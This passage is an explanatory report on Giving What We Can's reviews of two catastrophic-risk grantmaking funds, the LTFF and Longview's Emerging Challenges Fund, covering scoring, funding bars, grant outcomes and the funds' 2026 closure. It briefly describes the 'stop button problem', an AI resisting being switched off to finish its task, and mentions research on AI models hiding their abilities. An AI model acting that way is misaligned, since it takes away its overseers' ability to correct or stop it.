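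The decision on the Happier Lives Institute was closer. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* calls it "unusually difficult" and says that reasonable people could disagree. When the researchers applied assumptions from the institute's more recent work to its older estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, the estimate rose to roughly the level of the institute's top charities. The paper also questions how the institute weighed evidence on Friendship Bench, a therapy program with low attendance and smaller measured effects than research on similar programs had suggested.

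In its reply to Giving What We Can (2025), the institute agreed that its assumptions were inconsistent and promised to fix them. It still thought the comparison was premature, because researchers have little direct data on how preventing malaria affects people's happiness.

### Checking calculations and checking judgment

GiveWell publishes its calculations, so the researchers could check them. In 2023 they found only minor substantive problems in its reasoning, though they noted that much depended on subjective choices, such as how to compare saving a life with improving one. In 2025 they checked its work on vitamin A supplements and two other grants, including one for treating malnutrition, and again found it careful.

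Giving What We Can's researchers could do much less at the LTFF and the ECF. Townsend notes that experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, that much of the work is new, and that there is no agreed way to measure it. The researchers also weren't specialists in these risks. They could check whether grantmakers had asked sensible questions, such as what other funders would do, and whether a project's theory of change made sense, but these checks couldn't establish that the project would be useful.

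This gives an advantage to funds that don't publish calculations. Founders Pledge's health fund made specific claims, and the researchers turned it down partly because some of the numbers were wrong. A fund that says only that a grant looks promising can't be turned down for that reason. Giving What We Can acknowledges more generally that its recommendations can only be as good as the evaluation work available in each area.

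### Objections about confidence and timing

One reader compared the reports and thought Giving What We Can was less confident in the LTFF and the ECF than in its health and animal recommendations. The reader had assumed the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell, partly because Giving What We Can usually recommended them together.

The researcher who had written both reports on catastrophic risk funds, and had since left Giving What We Can, replied that its goal is to help donors do the most good according to their own worldview. The most thoroughly checked option doesn't always do this. Someone very worried about AI might reasonably choose the LTFF over GiveWell even if the LTFF's evaluations were worse. This is a good answer to where to give, but it doesn't help donors who misunderstand what a recommendation means. When someone suggested that Giving What We Can signal how strong each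 evaluation was, the researcher saw no easy fix and worried that warning labels could make the funds look worse than they were. Giving What We Can could avoid that by printing the date of the last review beside each recommendation, with a line on what the reviewers could check.

For the AI-related funds, that date would have been 2023 until they closed. Giving What We Can had planned to review Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in 2024, but it reviewed no evaluators in that area that year. In late 2025 it named the LTFF and the ECF among its next priorities for a repeat review, but in 2026 both funds announced that they were closing.

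The delay mattered because the funds kept making grants. About three-quarters of the money the ECF granted before it closed went out after 2023. Three years is a long time to rely on a review of any small team, even though evaluators may change more slowly than charities do. Giving What We Can had treated one researcher's departure as a reason to doubt Founders Pledge's health fund.

A reader proposed reviewing all the evaluators in one cause area in the same year and moving to another area the next. Giving What We Can agreed that this would be ideal, since it would then apply the same standards to them at the same time, but said it lacked the staff and had trouble coordinating the evaluators' schedules.

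Another reader feared that health and animal evaluators would become steadily more rigorous while those working on long-term risks fell behind. Giving What We Can answered that its reviews put pressure on evaluators in every area, because one that fails to improve can lose its place to a rival. ACE's changes between 2023 and 2024 suggest this can work. But the pressure depends on evaluators expecting another review, and neither the LTFF nor the ECF had a second one.

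## Giving What We Can's review of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) mostly gave small sums to people starting a project or career. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000. Many covered a few months of living costs for somebody moving into AI safety research. Others paid for workshops, videos or the first months of a new organization. A former chair of the fund considers its support for MATS, a training program, among its best grants.

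### How the managers chose grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) says the fund's managers chose grants through a mixture of independent voting and discussion. The manager most enthusiastic about each grant then usually wrote up the reasons for it. The managers gave away $923,150 in that round.

The fund later received too many applications to work this way. In 2020 it received 211 and funded 34 (16%). In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263 (30%), for about $9.1 million. The acceptance rate probably rose in part because funding was plentiful for much of 2022.

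Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023), two of the fund's managers, explain the system it used by then. Each application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above the funding bar. In practice, most applications got a review from only one manager, whose work the chair then checked.

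Suppose a graduate asks for $40,000 to spend six months studying whether AI models hide their abilities. The principal investigator scores the application 4 and two colleagues each score it 2, for an average of 2.67. The average needed for funding was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, then 2.9 from the summer of 2023. The graduate would have received the grant under the first two thresholds but not the third. If both colleagues had been too busy to score the application, its average would have been 4, which is high enough for funding under all three.

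An average can also hide disagreement, since scores of 5, 5 and -1 have the same average as scores of 3, 3 and 3. A funder looking for a few very large successes might prefer the application with mixed scores because two managers think it is exceptional, while a more cautious funder would want to know what worried the third.

Zhang and Parikh concede that the scores were precise only near the funding bar. Managers were mainly judging how likely a grant was to deserve funding, and didn't spend time deciding whether an obvious yes was a 4 or a 5. A grant that scored 4 was therefore not necessarily twice as good as one that scored 2.

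The managers rarely calculated a grant's benefits. One guessed that they made explicit rough calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had made such calculations for whole classes of grants, such as websites or stipends for independent researchers, and then relied on rules of thumb for individual cases.

They also compared applications with an imaginary grant that was only just worth making. If that break-even grant costs $20,000 and an applicant wants $60,000, the manager asks whether three break-even grants would do more good. This comparison accounts for cost without needing a unit of benefit. However, it depends on the manager having a consistent idea of a break-even grant, and two managers may have different ideas of one.

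The bar moved with the fund's income. To show donors what their money would buy, Zhang and Parikh invented grants by blending real applications, and sorted them by how much the fund would have to raise over six months before it could afford them:

| Raised in six months | Funding bar | Example of a grant the fund could add |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety |
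| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of essays on AI into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $58,000 for a communications firm to train staff at longtermist organizations |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers don't find very useful |

With the bar at 2.9 in August 2023, a new donor was paying for grants that fell between the first and second rows of the table. This information is much more useful to a donor than a list of past successes, and few funders publish anything like it. Open Philanthropy was also adding $2 for every $1 other donors gave, up to $3.5 million. A $1,000 gift could therefore bring the fund $3,000, although the real gain was smaller if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent its $2,000 on something nearly as good.

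### What the reviewers concluded

Giving What We Can published a summary of its review in November 2023, along with its decision to recommend the fund. The summary gives these reasons:

- The LTFF attracted high-quality applicants and had a good basic process for choosing among them.
- It had room for much more funding, which made it more likely that extra donations would be cost-effective.
- The researchers knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks.

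They didn't find a justifiable reason to prefer either the LTFF or Longview's public fund, so they recommended both.

Giving What We Can also found two faults with the fund. Its managers recorded too little of their reasoning, and what they did record needed to be better and more varied. They were also slow to answer applicants. The median wait between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days because some people waited far longer. One person who applied in April 2023 had emailed twice in four months without a reply. A fund that answers slowly can lose its best candidates, since someone who can't wait for a stipend will take another job.

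Giving What We Can blamed both faults mainly on a lack of grantmaking capacity. The figures support this. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while most of the managers had other jobs and worked on the fund perhaps 3 to 10 hours a week. If six managers averaged six hours each, they had less than two hours per application, including time to question applicants and check references.

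Some of the problems followed from deliberate choices as well as limited capacity. The chair had replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications, which brought in good projects but left busy people with constant deadlines. The chair had also stopped requiring detailed public reports and let grantees ask for privacy, believing that the fund would do more good by making grants than by explaining them. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, chose to stay out of the public reports.

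The fund also had a choice about whom to hire. Its chair hesitated to recruit good researchers because grantmaking would take them away from their research, and had found that weaker recruits added to the chair's own workload. A former manager argued for hiring people with less expertise and more time. The fund kept its part-time experts, so the shortage that Giving What We Can had identified continued.

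### The limits of the review

The reviewers had limited access to the LTFF's information, partly because the fund hadn't kept its records with an outside evaluation in mind. They had little expertise in catastrophic risks and limited help from experts. They also had conflicts of interest, because Giving What We Can and EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, were then both projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. A member of the research team acknowledged this, but said that the team had no obligation to recommend EA Funds' products and hoped that the published criticisms would show its independence. The criticisms were substantive but did not change the recommendation.

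Townsend lists three matters of special interest about Longview's fund: the quality of its process, the cost-effectiveness of its past grants, and how it compares with the LTFF. The published findings on the LTFF cover its process and how it compares with Longview's fund, but not what its past grants achieved.

That gap matters because the other reasons can't fill it. Room for more funding, for example, makes it likely that the next grant will be about as good as the last one, but it doesn't show that the last one was good. Suppose one fund could spend another $10 million at 3 points of good per $100,000, and a second could spend only $500,000 but at 8 points per $100,000. The first has 20 times as much room, yet someone with $100,000 should give to the second.

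The LTFF clearly had room for more funding. Its managers estimated that the higher bar for grants at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of those they had made earlier that year. After the review, the fund published fictionalized versions of the most promising applications it had recently rejected for lack of money, including one for $25,000 to continue research. The fund's *The grant decision boundary* later did the same for applications that had narrowly passed or failed. These lists came with appeals for donations, and the managers themselves had judged which applications were promising.

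The lack of a better option is even weaker evidence of how much good a donation will do. Giving What We Can had reviewed only one other fund in this area. In a question-and-answer session that month, it said that an evaluator's recommendations might be the best available "even if we weren't particularly impressed by the quality of the work." A donor who has to choose can still reasonably follow such recommendations.

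The quality of the applicants is more direct evidence, but some successful applicants may have looked better than they were because the managers already knew them. The former manager who wanted to hire people with more time said that managers had relied heavily on their personal networks, so people they knew were much more likely to get money. The managers found it harder to spot talented strangers and to judge ambitious new organizations, which took longer to investigate.

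A reader of Giving What We Can's November announcement asked whether the recommended funds should publish more of their reasoning. The reader noted that the LTFF explained only a tiny minority of its grants and had published almost no follow-up on what they achieved.

### What happened to the early grantees

In 2021, an outside researcher tried to find out what the fund's grantees had produced. The study covered the November 2018 and April 2019 grant rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years. The researcher searched the web and two discussion forums for each grantee's work and compared it with the purpose of the grant.

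| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

On this count, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. The researcher could find very little about six of the grantees, who had received 36% of the money, so the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. The researcher left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest.

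One success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he released over the next two years averaged 107,000. The researcher couldn't establish whether the viewers went on to do anything about AI. A $50,000 grant went to a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective giving. The organizer said the grant kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself. The researcher judged that this grant had succeeded as much as expected. The other individual ratings stayed private to spare the grantees embarrassment, so outsiders can't check them.

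These results are decent evidence that the managers usually backed people who did what they had promised, but they don't measure how much good the grants did. In hits-based giving, a fund with fewer successes can do more good if one of them is large enough. The researcher was a little disappointed by the results, while one reader of the study thought so many successes meant that the fund wasn't taking enough risk.

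The study is also less informative about the LTFF at the time of Giving What We Can's review. In 2019 the managers discussed grants together and published long explanations of many of them. By 2023 the team had largely changed, and it was making more than 20 grants a month, usually on the judgment of one manager and the chair.

The managers knew that donors wanted newer evidence. In 2023 they said they were working on evaluations of past grants, especially those that paid people to learn skills, and hoped to involve outside groups to reduce bias. Their informal checks suggested that these grants were often useful. This was encouraging for donors who already trusted the managers, but other donors had no evidence they could examine themselves.

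### The video game

In July 2022 the fund approved $100,000 for the company Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game meant to explain the "stop button problem" to the public and to people in technical fields. The problem is that an AI with a task to complete has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it couldn't then finish the task. A critic who later looked for the results found almost nothing, and pointed out that Robert Miles had already explained the problem in two videos in 2017.

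The manager who had led the evaluation agreed that the grant looked bad in hindsight and would probably not pass again. It dated from the peak of the boom that FTX's money had helped create, when good projects were hard to find. The manager added that most early ventures of this kind fail, and that $100,000 buys only a few months of a good software engineer's time at market rates.

Another member of the team said that grantees signed an agreement and reported every six months, and that the fund could reclaim money used for another purpose. They believed the company had put in the hours it promised, so there was no case for demanding a refund. Paying in stages would have limited the loss, but agreeing on the stages could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

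The managers disagreed about whether even a good game would have been worth the money. One cited a popular game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days but, as far as this manager knew, had led nobody to work on AI safety. The lead evaluator knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through the game and thought this alone was probably worth over $100,000.

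One failure is weak evidence about a fund that made hundreds of grants. The $100,000 was about 1% of what the LTFF gave away in the year to March 2023. The critic claimed to have found many worse cases, but a list of cases chosen because they failed can't show how common failure was. Measuring that would require a random sample or a review of every grant from a given year.

The broader complaint was that donors expected analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's. The lead evaluator begged them not to, saying that no such analysis exists for work on the long-term future and that anyone who offers it is lying. The manager wrote that donors who want that level of rigor should give to global health charities instead of the LTFF, but predicted that they would do far less good there.

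The difference in grant sizes supports part of this answer. The average LTFF grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's average is over $5 million. If GiveWell spends 1% of a $5 million grant on investigating it, that is $50,000, which is more than a typical LTFF grant. It would be unreasonable to expect a fund to spend more than the value of a grant on investigating it.

The answer is less convincing as a reason not to review past grants, because a fund can skip the detailed forecast for each grant and still find out later what a sample of its grantees did. One reader suggested spending about 2% of the grant budget on an outside evaluator. On the LTFF's $9.1 million a year, that would have been about $180,000, enough to fund one person for about a year. Other readers expected donors to resist the cost. The lead evaluator said that better public reviews of past grants would be a top priority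 with more time, so limited capacity was again the obstacle.

### Why the fund closed

The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the personal view of one of them, who warns that the others may not agree with all of it.

When the fund began in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety. By 2026 several funders had large programs for technical research, career changes and policy, and the fund's managers had other projects they considered more valuable. One manager, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.

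The fund's legal structure also constrained its grantmaking. EA Funds is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, and some of the grants that most excited the author were legally awkward for CEA, such as grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics. The author had begun to avoid considering grants that would cause CEA trouble.

The author also defended the part-time model that had caused many delays, arguing that people who make grants all day lose touch with research and with building organizations. This makes it hard for them to develop strong views about neglected ideas. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. Giving What We Can had treated the shortage of grantmaking time as a weakness, while the managers saw it partly as a tradeoff for better judgment, and neither had results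 that could settle the disagreement.

The managers decided to keep control of about $2.8 million of the roughly $3.7 million that remained, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. They planned to spend much of this through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, including money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

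Habryka was helping to send the LTFF's money to a platform he had founded. Lightcone waived its 5% fee, which would have been up to $140,000 on $2.8 million. A reader welcomed this but pointed out that the larger conflict of interest was over who would get the grants, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it.

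The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to a new fund at EA Funds.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund has a full-time team. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously ran the AI grant program at the Astralis Foundation, and EA Funds was hiring a second grantmaker when it announced the launch. Parikh, who led the LTFF, advises the team.

Lundin's fund will focus on AI safety research, AI policy, and the training and forecasting that support them. It will consider biosecurity and nuclear projects only if they also concern AI. A small share of its funding may go to other questions, such as whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* advises people to donate elsewhere if they doubt that AI will be transformative.

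EA Funds expects many new donations from people who have grown rich from AI, and believes the field has too few organizations to use the money well. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens. The fund hopes that quick, reliable funding will persuade more people to leave a secure job and start something. Like the LTFF, the fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to make up for the rest.

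Its plans address both faults Giving What We Can found in 2023. It promises quarterly reports with examples of its reasoning, the first before the end of 2026. It also aims to answer applicants quickly, but won't commit to a specific response time until it knows it can meet it. EA Funds sensibly asks donors to judge it by the reports rather than the launch announcement.

Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* states that the 2023 conclusion doesn't carry over, because the managers are new and the remit is slightly different. The LTFF's managers had retired the old name for a similar reason. They thought the fund's record reflected the judgment of particular people, and a new team shouldn't inherit a reputation it hadn't earned.

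The original reasons for the recommendation all need checking again. Open applications may attract the same sort of people as before, but applicants can now also go to Lightcone Commons, which has already received most of the LTFF's applications. The selection process is new. The fund says it could use several times its initial money, as the LTFF could, but nobody outside the fund has seen which grants the extra money would pay for. There are also more funders in the field than in 2023, so it is harder to assume there is no better option.

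Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the new fund, but considers it a good sign that the old managers passed it $0.9 million they could have given out as grants themselves. This is a fairly weak sign, because the managers also wanted to wind up the LTFF without lowering their funding bar much to spend the last of its money, and the transfer helped them do that.

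## Giving What We Can's review of Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund

Giving What We Can's researchers found fewer faults in the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) than in the LTFF. Their report also follows two of Longview's grants step by step, without naming the recipients, and shows what the researchers checked and where they had to rely on what Longview told them.

### What the reviewers saw

By August 2023 the ECF had announced nine grants. Longview gave the researchers at least partial access to its private material on all of the fund's grants, along with records of its other work. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, lists what they received:

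- almost the full case for several ECF grants, and for the others only the write-ups that Longview had sent to donors, which generally covered fewer of the points its staff had considered;
- some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, several with follow-up documents;
- Longview's internal guide to making grants, and the questionnaires it sends to grantees;
- an annotated list of its experts and advisors.

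The size of Longview's network of experts surprised the researchers. The grant files showed that these experts had discussed the case for and against particular grants. The researchers also saw examples of projects that Longview had helped to shape, and of a new organization that it had been closely involved in funding from the start. This evidence was useful because the fund took no applications and depended on its staff to find projects.

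Giving What We Can's reviewers saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then declined. One of their starting questions was how often an evaluator turns down a charity after beginning a serious investigation, and one case isn't enough to answer it. If Longview rejects few projects at this stage, it makes most of its choices earlier, when staff decide which projects to investigate closely.

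### Why they reviewed all of Longview's grantmaking

At first the researchers didn't know whether they were reviewing the ECF, all of Longview's grantmaking or Longview's ability to recommend charities. Townsend says it was a mistake to take so long to settle this. They eventually also examined Longview's other grants, because the ECF often supported projects that somebody else would have paid for.

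If a Longview client would otherwise have funded one of the ECF's grants, a donation to the ECF in effect paid for whatever Longview recommended to that client next, which might not be on the fund's published list. The fund overlapped with Longview's work for clients from the beginning, since Longview picked the fund's first grants from projects it had found through its general work.

The freed money could also belong to Open Philanthropy, which Giving What We Can hadn't reviewed. When the fund opened in 2022, Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can warned that people who didn't share these funders' values might not want to give to it. The warning was fair, but Open Philanthropy could still decide where part of an ECF donation ended up.

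The researchers therefore wanted to know how well Longview worked with other funders. They found references to cases in which Longview and another funder had agreed how much each would pay and shared their internal reasoning with each other. This persuaded them that Longview was coordinating thoughtfully, but they didn't check any example in detail.

Some ECF grants probably did pay for work that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund August 2023 grants report* (2023) gives a reason to think so for two of that round's five grants. The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics got $80,000 towards the salary of a director of research and administration, because most of its government and foundation money was reserved for research itself. NTI | Bio, the biosecurity program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, got $100,000 for a project to discourage states from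 developing biological weapons, which Longview believed the program couldn't otherwise afford. The two grants made up about a third of the round's $562,000.

### A technical grant from the ECF

The ECF made the first of the two anonymized grants to a project that another funder had referred to Longview. The researchers thought there were good reasons for the ECF in particular to fund it, but those reasons are confidential, so readers can't judge them.

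Longview's staff consulted two independent specialists, whom Townsend describes as arguably among the best qualified people for this grant. They also asked the project's previous funder, which had its own technical expertise, and collected references on the people involved. The references were very positive. The staff engaged with the technical details themselves and explained them clearly enough for Giving What We Can's researchers to follow.

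The staff worked out what would happen to the project without the grant and made a clear case that the money would be especially valuable. They also considered how much to give, and made some of the funding depend on the project's performance in its first year, which Longview had a specific plan for checking. The LTFF's $100,000 video game grant had no such conditions. A fund that makes five grants in a round has more time to set them than the LTFF had.

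The researchers looked for missing considerations and faulty inferences and found no significant ones. However, they had no direct experience of the field and relied on Longview and its advisors for most of the key premises. Of the people Longview consulted, the two specialists probably provided the best evidence. A previous funder has some interest in believing that its grant was a good idea, and references tend to be favorable.

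### An older grant with results to check

Longview had made the second grant several years earlier, outside the ECF. This time the researchers knew the grantee and felt able to judge the reasoning behind the grant, and enough time had passed for them to look at its results.

In its file, Longview discussed possible conflicts of interest and reviewed the grantee's evaluation of its own impact in reasonable depth. It also covered ways the work could do harm and reasons past success might not continue. The researchers agreed that the people had good track records, but the file contained no negative points about them, which suggested to the researchers that Longview had not been fully even-handed.

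Several funders wanted to support this grantee, which made it difficult to decide how large the grant should be. Longview had removed its calculation from the copy it shared, but the researchers could see that the calculation was meant to keep funders from waiting for each other to give first. In a hypothetical case, a group needs $1 million, and both Longview and another funder want to support it. If Longview offers to fill whatever gap is left, it saves money by letting the other funder go first, and the other funder can reason the same way. Longview could remove its own reason to wait by offering $500,000 regardless of what the other funder does.

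Longview also made concrete forecasts of what the grantee would achieve on several key measures, and described what a bad outcome might look like. It later wrote two follow-up documents, but neither fully compared the forecasts with the results. The researchers made the comparison themselves using public information and found that the grantee had met or exceeded Longview's expectations.

This is the only grant whose results the report checks against a forecast. The outcome is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence about the grantee than about Longview's forecasting, because a cautious forecast is easy to beat. Townsend doesn't say who chose the six files from outside the ECF. If Longview did, it may have tended to pick its better work. For a future review, Townsend wanted to look at more of the ECF's "hits," its best past grants. That would help show how much good the fund can do at its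 best, but donors would learn more about a typical grant from a random sample.

### Faults in the process

The files varied in depth. Some investigations covered fewer of the questions on Longview's own list, and at least one barely discussed how large the grant should be. The researchers didn't know whether Longview had done less work on these grants or had shared less of it. They didn't consider the variation a serious problem, since the longer files were mostly for the larger grants.

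Longview's use of forecasts was a clearer weakness. Longview now promises donors on its website that it will make quantitative predictions for each grant it recommends, but in 2023 forecasts were optional in its investigations. Longview told the researchers that it checked them only when it renewed a grant.

Checking forecasts only for renewed grants can be badly misleading. Suppose Longview makes 20 grants and gives each a 70% chance of meeting its main target, but only 10 succeed. It then renews nine of the successes and one of the failures. If it checks only those ten, it will find that nine met their targets and conclude that its forecasts were too cautious, when they were too optimistic. Checking all 20 would take more time, but Longview is most likely to find its mistakes among the grants it didn't renew.

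The last criticism applied partly to Giving What We Can itself. When the researchers could see Longview's internal reasoning on an ECF grant, it almost always included possible downsides or a case against the grant, but the fund's public reports left these out. Giving What We Can had written those reports and took much of the blame. Townsend thought the LTFF published less information overall, but that what it published was more balanced.

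The grant to NTI | Bio shows how little donors saw of the case against a grant. SoGive, another charity evaluator, had recently written about the Nuclear Threat Initiative's financial reserves. The public report mentions this in a footnote, which says the reserves weren't directly relevant because the grant was restricted to work that was unlikely to happen otherwise. It adds that the fund took no view on SoGive's post. But a donor would want to know why an organization with reserves won't pay for the work itself.

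### Does Longview need a funding bar?

Longview had no set measure of how much good a grant does and no defined funding bar. Giving What We Can had started out by asking whether an evaluator had a clear bar and a transparent test for meeting it. Several of the other evaluators it reviewed in 2023, including the LTFF, used such systems.

Longview instead ranked its current options roughly and funded the top ones. It also considered whether to save the money for later or pass a project to another funder. When the researchers questioned this, Longview replied that defining a bar and keeping it up to date takes a lot of work that could go into finding or investigating grants. It said it made few enough grants to keep track of how they compared, and would reconsider if the number grew.

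The researchers found this persuasive. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, Hoeijmakers, Alana HF and Townsend (2023) made a similar point about evaluators in general. They said that when metrics force more precision than the evidence supports, a subjective judgment may be more sensible.

The LTFF's experience supports part of Longview's defense. Five projects make only 10 possible pairs, so a small team can compare each one with every other. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the LTFF received 825 applications in those 11 months. An average month's 75 applications make 2,775 pairs. The LTFF's managers mostly assessed applications one at a time, and needed a shared standard so that no manager was much stricter than another.

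Even then, the LTFF's bar alone didn't determine which grants it made. When its income became uncertain in 2023, the fund in effect went back to ranking grants. It put roughly the bottom 40% of those above its bar on hold, according to a comment on the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023).

The two methods are also more similar than they sound, because any funder that ranks projects and stops when the money runs out has a bar, even if it never writes the number down. For the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score, then added up their costs from the top down. The bar for each possible budget was the score at which the money ran out.

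A written bar is most useful for comparing one round with the next. Suppose a fund gets $300,000 in each of two rounds, and every project costs $100,000. The first round offers three projects worth 5, 3 and 2 points. The second offers five projects worth 9, 8, 7, 6 and 6 points.

| Rule | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top three each time | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 9 + 8 + 7 = 24 | 34 |
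| Fund anything worth at least 5 and save the rest | 5 | 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 6 = 36 | 41 |

Longview can get the higher total without a bar, because it considers saving money for later projects. But its staff would have to remember how good earlier projects were and guess how good later ones will be. With a written bar, they have to state that guess and can later check whether it was right. However, a written bar can go out of date quickly, as the LTFF's did when it changed twice in under a year.

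Longview's defense therefore explains well how it chooses among a few projects, but gives outsiders less reason to trust its decision to spend at all. Unlike the LTFF's bar, a private ranking also can't show donors what the next dollar would fund. The case for ranking has probably weakened since 2023, because Longview now has more staff and directs far more money. The process on Longview's website still depends on two people considering a grant "exceptional," a word the site doesn't define.

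### How the two funds differed

The researchers described differences between the funds that might help donors choose, but didn't say which fund was better. The table combines their findings with figures from the funds' grant reports.

| | ECF | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Share going to AI | Smaller (54% of the money announced by August 2023) | Larger |
| Usual recipients | Larger organizations that want to hire staff or run a project | Individuals and small or new projects |
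| Average grant | $82,000 (first nine grants) | $38,000 (May 2023 to March 2024) |
| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
| Legibility | Required, at least to some degree | Not required |
| Likely effect of a donation | More likely to free another funder's money | More likely to pay for something that would otherwise go unfunded |
| Quality of process | Less room for improvement | More room for improvement |

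Townsend warns that a better process doesn't guarantee better grants, since a carefully investigated grant to an ordinary project may do less good than a quick grant to an excellent one. In 2022 Townsend suspected that some of the LTFF's small grants were more cost-effective than a typical ECF grant would be, but no longer thought so after studying both funds.

In 2023, donors convinced that AI was by far the greatest danger had reason to prefer the LTFF, though less so as the ECF moved towards AI. So did donors who thought the best projects are hard to explain. The ECF suited donors who wanted to understand where their money went or to spread it over several risks.

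A gift to the ECF could free some of Open Philanthropy's money for other uses, while a gift to the LTFF could bring more of it into that fund through the two-for-one match. Donors therefore also had to decide what they thought of Open Philanthropy. Townsend's list of differences between the funds omits this.

Suppose the LTFF's next grants do 5 points of good per $100,000. A matched gift of $100,000 brings the fund $300,000, which does 15 points of good, but it takes $200,000 from Open Philanthropy's other grants. If those grants would have done 4 points per $100,000, the loss is 8 points and the net gain is 7. If they would have done 6, the loss is 12 and the net gain is only 3. The match made the LTFF a better choice for donors who thought it spent money better than Open Philanthropy did, and a worse one for those who thought the opposite.

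### Does not knowing justify an equal split?

The researchers concluded that they couldn't usefully and justifiably compare what an extra dollar would do at each fund. They had little time, and thought grants against catastrophic risks were harder to compare than grants for health or animal welfare. Both funds seemed able to give away millions of dollars a year or more, so the researchers didn't expect money from their own Risks and Resilience Fund to make either fund's next grants much worse. They decided to give half of that money to each fund until the next review.

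Not knowing which fund is better isn't by itself a reason to split money equally between them. Suppose one fund does 8 points of good per $100,000 and the other does 4, and nobody can tell which is which. Giving $100,000 to the ECF, to the LTFF, or to both in any proportion does 6 points of good in expectation. An equal split guarantees 6 points, which appeals to people who dislike risk, but the Risks and Resilience Fund takes a hits-based approach, which accepts risk.

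Splitting would increase the expected good if each fund's grants got worse as it received more money. The researchers couldn't easily make that argument, because they had just said they expected little such effect. It also wouldn't justify equal shares. Giving What We Can sent each fund about $65,000 in its first payments, in early 2024. The LTFF was paying out that much about every four days, while for the ECF it was more than a tenth of the August 2023 round. If extra money lowers the quality of grants, it would probably do so sooner at the smaller fund, so the LTFF should have received more than half.

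The researchers said they might change the shares if their donations became a large part of either fund's grantmaking. By 2025, these donations made up about 40% of the ECF's income.

A reader of Giving What We Can's announcement objected to a similar decision about animal welfare, in which the researchers had split the money equally between the Animal Welfare Fund and one charity, The Humane League. The reader asked why, if the researchers trusted the fund's managers, they didn't give the fund everything and let the managers support the charity if they thought it was the best option. Hoeijmakers, the research director at the time of the reviews, replied that you can believe a fund can spend money well without deferring to it on everything, and that other donors might prefer the charity because they trust published evidence more than a grantmaker's judgment.

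The objection is weaker for the ECF and the LTFF. The LTFF specialized in small, early projects and the ECF in projects that were easy to explain, so neither would normally have made the other's grants. Giving everything to one fund would have excluded many of the projects the other could find.

Equal shares are also easy to explain. A 60–40 split would have implied a preference that the researchers couldn't defend. The Risks and Resilience Fund was meant as a default for people with different values, so giving half to each fund offered most of them something they might have chosen themselves. But when the researchers suggested that undecided donors divide their money equally among three causes, they admitted that this wasn't the best way to handle moral uncertainty, because people with different worldviews could do better by trading with one another.

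How much value the split loses depends on whether more research could have identified the better fund. With the invented scores of 8 and 4, knowing which fund is better would raise the value of each $100,000 from 6 points to 8. Giving What We Can had roughly $130,000 to divide in the first payment, so this knowledge would have been worth about another $43,000 in donations. That would justify several more weeks of a researcher's time, if a few weeks were enough to settle the question.

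## The Risks and Resilience Fund: how the reviews directed donations, and what happened when both funds closed

Giving What We Can opened the Risks and Resilience Fund in November 2023, the same month it published its reviews, so that donors could follow its conclusions without studying them. Donors had often been unsure how to choose between several recommended funds in one cause area, and the new fund gave them a single default. Giving What We Can set up similar funds for global health and animal welfare. If its researchers changed their minds about an evaluator, later donations would go elsewhere without the donor doing anything.

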